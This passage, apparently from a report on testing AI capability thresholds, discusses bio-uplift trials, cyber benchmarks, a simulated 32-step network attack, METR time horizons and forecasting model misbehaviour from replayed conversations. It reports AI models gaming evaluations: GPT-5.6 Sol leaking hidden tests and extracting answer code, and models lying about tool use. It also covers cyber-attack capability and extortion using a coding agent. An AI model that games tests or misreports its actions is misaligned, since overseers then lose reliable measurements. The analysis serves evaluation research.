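| Modelled success in all three core tasks | | | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) |
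| Modelled success in a typical task of this kind | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

The last two rows come from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted after the trial. It combines results from all five tasks and allows for differences in people's skill. A ratio of 1.42 means AI makes success about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval runs from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

Other results also suggest a modest benefit. People with AI successfully grew cells about six days earlier than people without it, and their group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a beginner how to handle equipment and what healthy cells look like.

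### What the trial can rule out

The trial does not rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, almost three times the actual rate. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The trial provides evidence against a very large effect. If a framework defined significant help as tripling a novice's chance of success in a typical task, the upper limit of 2.62 would rule that out for the models and people tested, at the usual level of confidence. It would not rule out a doubling. The frameworks give no such number, so readers can cite the trial as reassurance or as a warning without contradicting its data.

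The ratio for one task may not apply to a whole project. If a project needed five tasks in a row and AI multiplied the chance of success in each by 1.42, the chance of completing all five would rise almost sixfold. The model's estimate for the three core tasks together does not show this compounding, but its interval is wide. The trial also separated the tasks, so participants' errors in one did not carry over to the next.

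A ratio also doesn't measure the level of danger, because raising a success rate from 6.6% to 9.4% is about the same proportional increase as raising it from 0.01% to 0.014%. Estimating the extra harm also requires knowing how many people might make the attempt, how often they would succeed without AI, and what they would do with the result.

The participants fit Anthropic's threshold for known weapons fairly well, because that threshold concerns people with a basic technical background. Their results are weak evidence about the threshold for novel weapons, which concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. Experts can recognise bad suggestions and use good ones, so the same model might help such a team much more than it helped the novices.

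### The trial is a proxy too

Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus in place of a weapon and paid volunteers in place of a malicious group. The volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and the researchers had simplified some of the work, all of which made success easier than it would be in reality. Other conditions made it harder, because participants worked for four hours a day, could not ask anyone for help and had to stop after eight weeks. A determined group could take longer and hire someone with experience.

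These differences affect the success rates of both groups, but their effect on the ratio between those rates is less clear. An AI model might be more useful to people who have to find their own equipment and suppliers, which the trial did not test, and less useful to people who can ask a trained colleague.

The volunteers may also have got less from the models than a practised user would. They received only four hours of AI training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. The developers had turned off the safety classifiers for the trial, so the results reflect what the models can do without the safeguards in the public products.

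The models tested are now old. Participants began in June 2025 with the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 generation, and received GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst-case risk from frontier models. Newer models are outside the calibration range, in the sense used for fuel tubes. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore does not apply to them, though this does not prove that they give more uplift.

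A trial of this kind takes months to run and analyse, and developers now release new models faster than that. Testers could partly address this by repeating a small part of the trial, such as the cell-growing task, with each generation of models. Enough people succeed at that task for a moderate number of volunteers to reveal a change. But testers would have to assume that progress on this task reflects progress on the others. That assumption may not hold, because in the trial AI seemed to help with growing cells but not with completing the DNA assembly.

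### Anthropic's verdicts on newer models

In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that it had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Both can be true because a model can greatly help a team without replacing its leading specialist, so the verdict depends heavily on how the threshold is worded.

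Anthropic had revised that wording on 26 May 2026, two weeks before publishing the judgement. It calls the change a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new version, the model must be able to do the work of one of a small number of world-leading specialists, from design to use.

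Replacing a specialist is harder than assisting a team, so the new threshold is harder to cross in this respect. It may also be better, because it is based on the obstacle that Anthropic believes currently prevents such weapons, whereas almost any useful science tool assists a team. Still, outsiders cannot tell whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the earlier version. A developer that changes a threshold shortly before applying it could remove much of this doubt by publishing its verdict under both versions.

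The new wording is also harder to test. A developer can compare novices with and without AI, as Hong and colleagues did. Testing whether a model replaces a top specialist would require well-funded teams, with and without such a specialist, to work for a long time on a difficult problem that is safe but resembles weapons development. Few such specialists exist, so any trial would be small. Developers will probably rely heavily on expert opinion at this threshold.

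### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

Cyber tests are easier to run than laboratory trials because a computer can host both the attacker and the target. A common type is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on such an exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

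OpenAI said in December 2025 that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. It first applied that classification to a released model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, again as a precaution. It also assessed later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the next capability level, Critical. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, based on Astra's strong results in internal evaluations and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses in which the model could act through tools.

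OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models, and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI took these measures before it knew that Astra was Critical. A precautionary classification should prompt such early action, because a dangerous model can cause harm inside the company while testers are still deciding how dangerous it is.

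OpenAI had previously been unable to rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold, its highest. On 1 September, after more evaluations, *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company now believed the model met it. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber use. Crossing the threshold changed the safeguards and the timing of the release but did not prevent it.

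*OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that the evidence consisted of public and private benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The perfect score is strong evidence that Astra can do the tasks in the set, but it also means that the benchmark can no longer distinguish Astra from a more capable successor.

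The Critical threshold refers to many hardened, real-world critical systems and to work "without human intervention". OpenAI's announcement describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can exploit flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed occasional human help would fit the announcement's description but not the threshold. The announcement is a plain-language summary, and the company has not said that it relaxed the threshold, but the difference matters to anyone trying to check the classification. Because OpenAI chose the stricter safeguards, an error in the classification would probably be on the cautious side.

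### A simulated attack in 32 steps

A benchmark of separate tasks does not show whether a model can connect them into a complete attack. To test this, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, built a simulated company network. Taking full control of it requires 32 steps, which the attacker has to work out.

In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Because there were only ten attempts, the true completion rate for Mythos Preview on this network could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

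Completion rates on a long chain can also rise sharply with small gains in per-step reliability. If each step succeeds independently 90% of the time, an attacker completes all 32 steps in about 3% of attempts. This rises to 27% at 96% per step and 72% at 99%. A model that has never finished the chain may therefore be only slightly less reliable than one that often does, so a completion rate of zero is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. The average number of steps completed gives an earlier warning.

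The simulation has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. The test is therefore easier than attacking a well-defended network. If a security team had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping each step, an attacker would get through 32 steps undetected only 19% of the time, which would reduce a 30% completion rate to about 6%. Many organisations have much weaker defences than that, so the result may be more realistic for a small firm than for a bank.

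Other omissions make the test harder than a real attack. A real attacker can help the model when it gets stuck, give it better tools or buy stolen passwords. Attackers can also choose among thousands of networks and abandon the difficult ones, while the tested model has to break into the one it is given. Attackers can also keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

The institute could not correct for all this with one multiplier, because the errors depend on the attacker and the target. It could add the missing features one at a time, as with the aircraft battery. Running the same models with and without a simulated security team would show how much defence reduces completion and whether it changes the ranking, since a model that leads on the undefended network might fall behind if it sets off more alarms than another model.

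Tests of complex attacks can also draw attention away from simpler attacks. Jackson and colleagues argue that many thresholds focus too much on novel capabilities such as zero-days. They describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. A threshold based on zero-days could miss a model that lets many more people carry out attacks like this one.

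### From a score to a probability of harm

Yu and colleagues suggest converting a benchmark's failure rate into a rate for real use by multiplying the proportion of harmful requests that the model does not refuse by the proportion of real requests that are of that type. They illustrate this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and the WildChat conversations.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Answered harmful requests per million |
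|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,010 |

The last column uses the paper's formula, which does not produce the paper's printed figures of about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content. With either set of figures, refusal rates that differ by less than 20 percentage points correspond to very different numbers of answers.

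Much more has to happen before an answered request causes harm. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels on a principled basis. The review also found that 81% of the benchmarks test only for risks that their designers had already defined. The formula is also of little use for weapons, because requests from people capable of building one are so rare that no sample of ordinary conversations would measure their frequency, and one successful request could matter more than millions of others.

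For rare and serious harms, Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of the factors that lead to a harm, with probabilities for each factor and its effect on the next. Suppose 100 criminal groups a year attempt a certain attack, and 2% succeed without AI. Forty of them try to use a model, and its safeguards block 30. The ten that get access succeed 5% of the time, while the other 90 still succeed 2% of the time. The expected number of successful attacks then rises from 2 to 2.3 a year.

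A cyber test can help estimate only the 5% figure, and only if someone knows how test scores relate to success against real targets. If the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 20%, the model adds between 0.1 and 1.8 attacks a year. The other numbers have to come from elsewhere, and they may matter more. If the model also led 50 new groups to attempt the attack, and 2% of them succeeded, that would add one attack a year, more than three times the original 0.3. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes lower barriers to entry for attackers in its definition of cyber risk, but a benchmark score cannot measure how many more people will attempt attacks because of those lower barriers.

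When data are scarce, a network can start from weighted expert opinion. Suppose a specialist estimates that a model will succeed in 10% of attacks on a certain kind of computer network, and the analysts treat this estimate as equivalent to 20 earlier trials with two successes. If the model then succeeds in three of ten real tests, the combined estimate is five successes in 30 trials, or 17%. Further tests would gradually outweigh the specialist's guess. Because a precise-looking result can rest almost entirely on guesses, the analysts should publish the weights and show how the result changes when the guesses are left out.

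The largest gap in the data is the lack of evidence linking test scores to success in real attacks. Security firms could help fill it, because companies already pay them to attack live networks with permission. If the firms ran the same models on a benchmark, on the institute's simulated network and in these authorised attacks, they could fit a conversion line like the glove factory's and measure the scatter around it. They would also need records of failed criminal attacks, which victims often do not notice, and of how many attackers used AI, which investigators often cannot determine.

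Jackson and colleagues illustrated their method with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Phishing is a sensible place to start because it is common enough for analysts to compare predictions with what happens and correct the network. They cannot do this for an engineered pandemic. They could check a biological network only in parts, for example by measuring how often novices complete a harmless laboratory task, and the probability of the final harm would still depend largely on expert judgement.

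## Thresholds for autonomous work and AI research

An AI model can add to danger by speeding up the research that produces its successors, even if it helps no attacker. If a model takes over much of the coding and experimenting at an AI company, the next model arrives sooner and can do even more of the work. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that each round leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it helps build the next one. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

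Developers therefore set thresholds for this ability too. OpenAI's framework has a Critical level for AI self-improvement. Anthropic's threshold is the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one year. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

Nobody can run a year of research as a test, so developers and outside evaluators rely on coding benchmarks, suites of longer tasks, staff surveys and measurements of a company's own output.

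### The 50% time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known of these measurements. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. At the time, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

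As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to task length. Suppose the curve for one model gives these values:

| Time the task takes a person | Model's success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
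| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. It may finish a four-hour task in a few minutes, because the horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not how long it takes the model. The people METR pays to do the tasks know little about the project beforehand, much like new employees. Someone who knows the code well could be far quicker, so a four-hour horizon does not mean the model can replace four hours of an experienced engineer's work.

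### One model, three horizons

METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model's trial submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

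| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a developer had decided to tighten its security once a model's horizon reached 40 hours, a normal working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be below that threshold under METR's usual rule and above it under either of the other two. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

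None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Discarding cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion, which may well be right, on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on the time horizon.

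Cheating distorted the measurement so much partly because the suite has few long tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. If the curve has the same shape as in the example above, a model with a 40-hour horizon would solve 71% of 16-hour tasks, and a model with an 80-hour horizon would solve 83%. On five such tasks, they would average 3.6 and 4.2 successes, so one lucky success would change the score more than doubling the horizon would.

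Six runs on one task provide much less information than one run on each of six tasks, because GPT-5 either succeeded every time or failed every time on about two-thirds of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours.

The problem was visible before GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. If a skilled programmer costs $150 an hour, one attempt at a 200-hour task costs $30,000, and a reliable average requires attempts by several people.

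### Longer and messier tasks

METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The added tasks allow METR to measure longer time horizons, but estimated task lengths are less reliable than timed ones. If every estimate were twice the true length, the measured horizon would also be twice as long as it should be.

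The update also includes tasks that need judgement. Models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. But the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, have reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A developer tracking only the number of useful designs would have seen zero throughout that year and had no warning of the improvement.

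METR has also tried a measure based on money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI model and human researchers achieve the same improvement. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each further 1% gain in speed, and gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record.

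The resulting horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were random noise. The test uses real AI research, and its scale can accommodate tasks of any length. But it covers only one problem, which people had already worked on intensively, and METR says its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain.

### Code that passes and code that people want

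SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects, with automated tests that decide whether a model has solved each one. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 solutions by AI models and 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written the code. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so METR expressed the models' results as a share of that figure.

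Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI code that had passed the tests. On average, their acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some of the rejected code was only badly written, but some broke other parts of the program or did not solve the problem. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than Anthropic's models, so the benchmark may misrank models as well as overstate their performance.

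METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of better work. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor usually revises after getting comments. Poor style may also matter less in AI research, where a researcher may run a script once and throw it away. Weak evidence suggests that the gap was widening by 9.6 points a year, but the estimate falls to 4.1 points, well within the error, if the comparison includes only the best model at each date.

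Automated tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI found that tests in coding benchmarks can do this because they were written to check one particular change. METR saw this in only one of the 27 problems it checked.

A benchmark score also does not show whether a model makes its users more productive. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. That result is now dated, since the trial used models from early 2025. METR's progress report of February 2026 describes newer data on how AI speeds up developers, but by then METR was finding the experiment hard to repeat because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Developers who refuse to take part, or who withhold the tasks they want AI for, are probably the ones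 it helps most, so a trial without them would understate the benefit.

Much faster coding may not produce much more finished software. In September 2026, MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reported a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. Downloads showed no corresponding rise. An estimate of the growth in releases based on coding activity could have been six times too high.

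Research has the added difficulty of deciding what is worth finding out. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, which could still be as high as 78% after two failures. But they show that an agent can complete every technical step and still produce research that experts would not accept.

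### What developers measure about themselves

Staff at AI companies use the models for research every day, so the companies can observe real use that outsiders have to simulate. Most of the resulting figures are self-reported.

| Indicator | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research work that Claude "leads" under human supervision | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
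| Staff productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times that without AI | Anthropic's staff, in informal polls and interviews reported by METR |
| Success of agents on research tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% in March 2026, 46% in October | OpenAI |
| "Automated research intern" | Reached in September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Growth of benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, from Anthropic's data |

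The figure of 12, from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, deserves the most doubt, because the developers in the 2025 trial judged their own speed so badly. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk from the model was very low.

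Even if the staff are right, a company whose employees are 12 times as productive at their tasks may not progress 12 times as fast. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that if the other parts of research are a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise total output only up to a limit. For example, if coding takes half of a researcher's time, making it instantaneous would at most double output.

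OpenAI defines its research intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months after the announcement, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents working on their own succeeded at 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. Because the definition allows for human direction, a system may meet it and still fail most day-long tasks when left alone, so the intern milestone would be a poor threshold for autonomous work.

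The success rates also vary with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The average can therefore change with the mix of tasks, even if the model stays the same. If staff gave agents equal numbers of these two kinds of task, the overall rate would be 52%. If they learned to delegate four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would be 68%. iXBT (2026), a Russian technology site, reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they delegate. The average can also understate a model's improvement if staff respond to a better model by giving it harder problems.

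### Task length at work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such internal data with the benchmarks. He calculates that models succeed at least 80% of the time only on real tasks that would take a person up to about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Part of this gap arises because METR's times are for people new to the project. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for the full factor of ten would still leave a three- to fourfold gap.

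Tasks that a model fails regardless of length also lower its 80% horizon more than its 50% horizon. If the model in the earlier example also fails 15% of real tasks because the instructions are unclear or a tool is broken, it has to solve 94% of the rest to succeed 80% of the time overall. Its 80% horizon then drops from one hour to 15 minutes, while its 50% horizon drops from four hours to about 2.8. Naam has already adjusted the OpenAI figure for such failures and says that the adjustment hardly affects his conclusions. Still, a developer that moved its threshold from the benchmark to real tasks would need a separate conversion for each level of reliability.

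Naam's evidence is good reason to doubt that a model with a 40-hour horizon on a benchmark can do a week's work in a company. It is weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up research, because a model that fails half of its long tasks can still save time if researchers can spot the failures easily. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that this is often difficult, since work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

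### Anthropic's doubling criterion

Anthropic's criterion of a sustained doubling of progress avoids many of these problems because it refers to the result of research. It is still a proxy, since the company measures progress mainly by how fast its models' benchmark scores rise. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version of the same document and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

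METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It judged that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from benchmark scores alone was 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

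The data are too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If the company had to rule the capability out, as developers do for weapons, it would need an upper estimate below two, and none of these ranges has one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic's models have already crossed it.

The answer also depends on what caused the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7, which would be below the threshold. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, whereas METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not. Outsiders can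 hardly settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

The criterion can also be confirmed only late. A company needs many months of faster progress to establish a sustained doubling, and the models responsible are already in use during that time. Tests before public release also come late, because this threshold concerns use inside the company, which can begin before release. METR (2026) had ten working days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and by then Anthropic had already finished training more capable models for internal use.

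A developer can allow for the delay by acting before models reach the dangerous level. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, and stronger security takes eight months to install, the developer has to start work on it when models reach a quarter of the length it considers dangerous.

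## Checking test predictions against what happens in use

Few AI capability thresholds have a record of outcomes to check them against, but crash-test ratings do. The United States government records every fatal crash, and more than 23,000 people died in passenger vehicles there in 2009 alone.

### Crash ratings and death rates

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has crash-tested new cars since 1995 and rated them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In its original test, a car travelling at 64 km/h hits a deformable barrier with 40% of its front. IIHS's *Test performance predicts outcomes in real-world crashes* (2004) compared these ratings with 12 years of fatal crashes. When two vehicles of similar type met head-on, the driver of one rated good was about 74% less likely to die than the driver of one rated poor.

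This comparison reduces the risk of confounding, where some other difference between the drivers or their crashes explains the result. Both drivers were in the same collision, so a difference in road or closing speed cannot account for it. The researchers also adjusted for the vehicles' weight and the drivers' age and sex. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 28% to 91% (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026, *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*). Across all crashes in the same analysis, the reduction was 34%, with an interval that includes zero.

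In 2003 IIHS added a side test in which a 1,500 kg barrier as tall as the front of a pickup hits the driver's side at 50 km/h. In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, Teoh and Lund compared the test results with ten years of driver deaths in left-side crashes.

| Rating for driver protection | Deaths per million vehicles per year | Deaths per 100,000 left-side crashes | Adjusted risk per crash, compared with poor |
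|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 4.35 | 92 | 70% lower |
| Acceptable | 6.81 | 136 | 64% lower |
| Marginal | 12.32 | 190 | 49% lower |
| Poor | 17.11 | 347 | |

Deaths per registered vehicle depend on how often a car crashes as well as how well it protects the driver. Counting deaths per crash removes the first factor and hardly changes the pattern, so fewer crashes do not explain the lower death rate in cars rated good. Teoh and Lund then adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, and the benefit of a good rating fell only from 76% to 70%. They included only vehicles with side airbags for the head and chest, so the airbags alone cannot explain the difference either.

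Drivers of poor-rated cars might still have more violent crashes. One way to check is to look at crashes that the test does not imitate. Per registered vehicle, people in good-rated cars died 68% less often when hit on their own side, but also 65% less often when hit from behind. Teoh and Lund attribute the wider benefit to stronger passenger compartments, which is plausible because the rating for the car's structure predicted deaths better than any reading from the dummies. But these figures are not adjusted for differences between drivers, which may explain some of the benefit.

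Seat belt use may also confound the results, because Schumacher and colleagues found that people in worse-rated vehicles wore belts less. When they calculated the benefit separately for people with and without belts, their estimate of the lives saved by better performance in IIHS tests from 1999 to 2024 fell from about 53,000 to 48,000. Part of the drop comes from leaving out deaths where belt use was unknown. All of these analyses come from IIHS, which has an interest in showing that its tests work.

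### Deaths in well-rated cars

Outcome data can also show what a test leaves out. By 2012, nearly every new car had a good rating in the original frontal test, yet drivers were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS studied serious crashes of good-rated vehicles and found that in about a quarter of them, only the front corner had hit something. It added a test in which 25% of the car's front hits a barrier, instead of the 40% in the original test. At first, only about one vehicle in ten earned a good rating.

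IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of vehicles rated good in the new test were 12% less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of those rated poor. Federal records do not identify corner crashes, so the researchers had to count all frontal ones, and the 12% is therefore not directly comparable with the 74%. If corner crashes cause a quarter of the deaths and the rating makes no difference to the rest, a 12% reduction overall means about 48% fewer deaths in the crashes that the test imitates.

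The side test also stopped distinguishing between cars. About one in five vehicles earned a good rating at first, and 99% did by 2019. Mueller and Arbelaez (2015), in *Occurrence of serious injury in real-world side impacts of vehicles*, examined crashes that had seriously injured people in good-rated cars. According to IIHS (2019), many of those crashes were more severe than the test and struck the car further forward. Engineers tried both changes. IIHS adopted a heavier, faster barrier, which delivered 82% more energy. Moving the impact forward, to match the field data, lowered the dummies' injury readings and so did not make the test harsher.

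IIHS kept most of the old measurements because it had checked them separately. All ten readings it examined were related to drivers' risk of death, with each extra centimetre of intrusion at the pillar between the doors adding about 3% to that risk. IIHS's *Few midsize cars excel in updated side crash test* shows that most of the seven midsize cars put through the updated test did not do well, although all seven had good ratings in the old one.

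Nonfatal injuries can also show whether a test predicts real outcomes. IIHS noticed from insurance claims that some seats protected people from whiplash better than others, although its old test had rated them all good. It then tested seats from 36 vehicle models at three speeds and looked for readings that matched the claims.

These checks test how well ratings rank vehicles more than how well they predict the level of risk. IIHS's *Latest driver death rates highlight dangers of muscle cars* explains that the ratings are useful for comparing vehicles only within the same size class. A good rating does not predict how many drivers will die, and checking the level of risk would require a numerical forecast.

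### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI has compared test predictions with what happened in use for its chatbot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), researchers took users' conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine were other unwanted behaviours, most of them deceptive, such as lying about the use of tools.

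The researchers used the share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour as the forecast. After the release, they used the same grader with the same instructions on production traffic, the real requests that users send, and compared the two rates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of these came from after the release of GPT-5.4, and the researchers used them to check their forecast for that model instead of replaying them. They made that forecast without seeing the outcomes, but studied the earlier models in retrospect.

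Even the GPT-5.4 forecast was made only partly before release. The researchers registered a first version in March 2026, improved the replay set-up after the model was out, and registered a revised version on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The table shows five of the 20 behaviours, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured after release |
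|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay did very well in the first row, correctly predicting that lying about tools would become three times as common. It failed badly in the last row, on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The replay suggested that this behavior had almost disappeared, but it had tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. A developer with a limit of 20 per 100,000 would have released the model believing that the rate was less than a tenth of the limit.

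### How good the forecasts were

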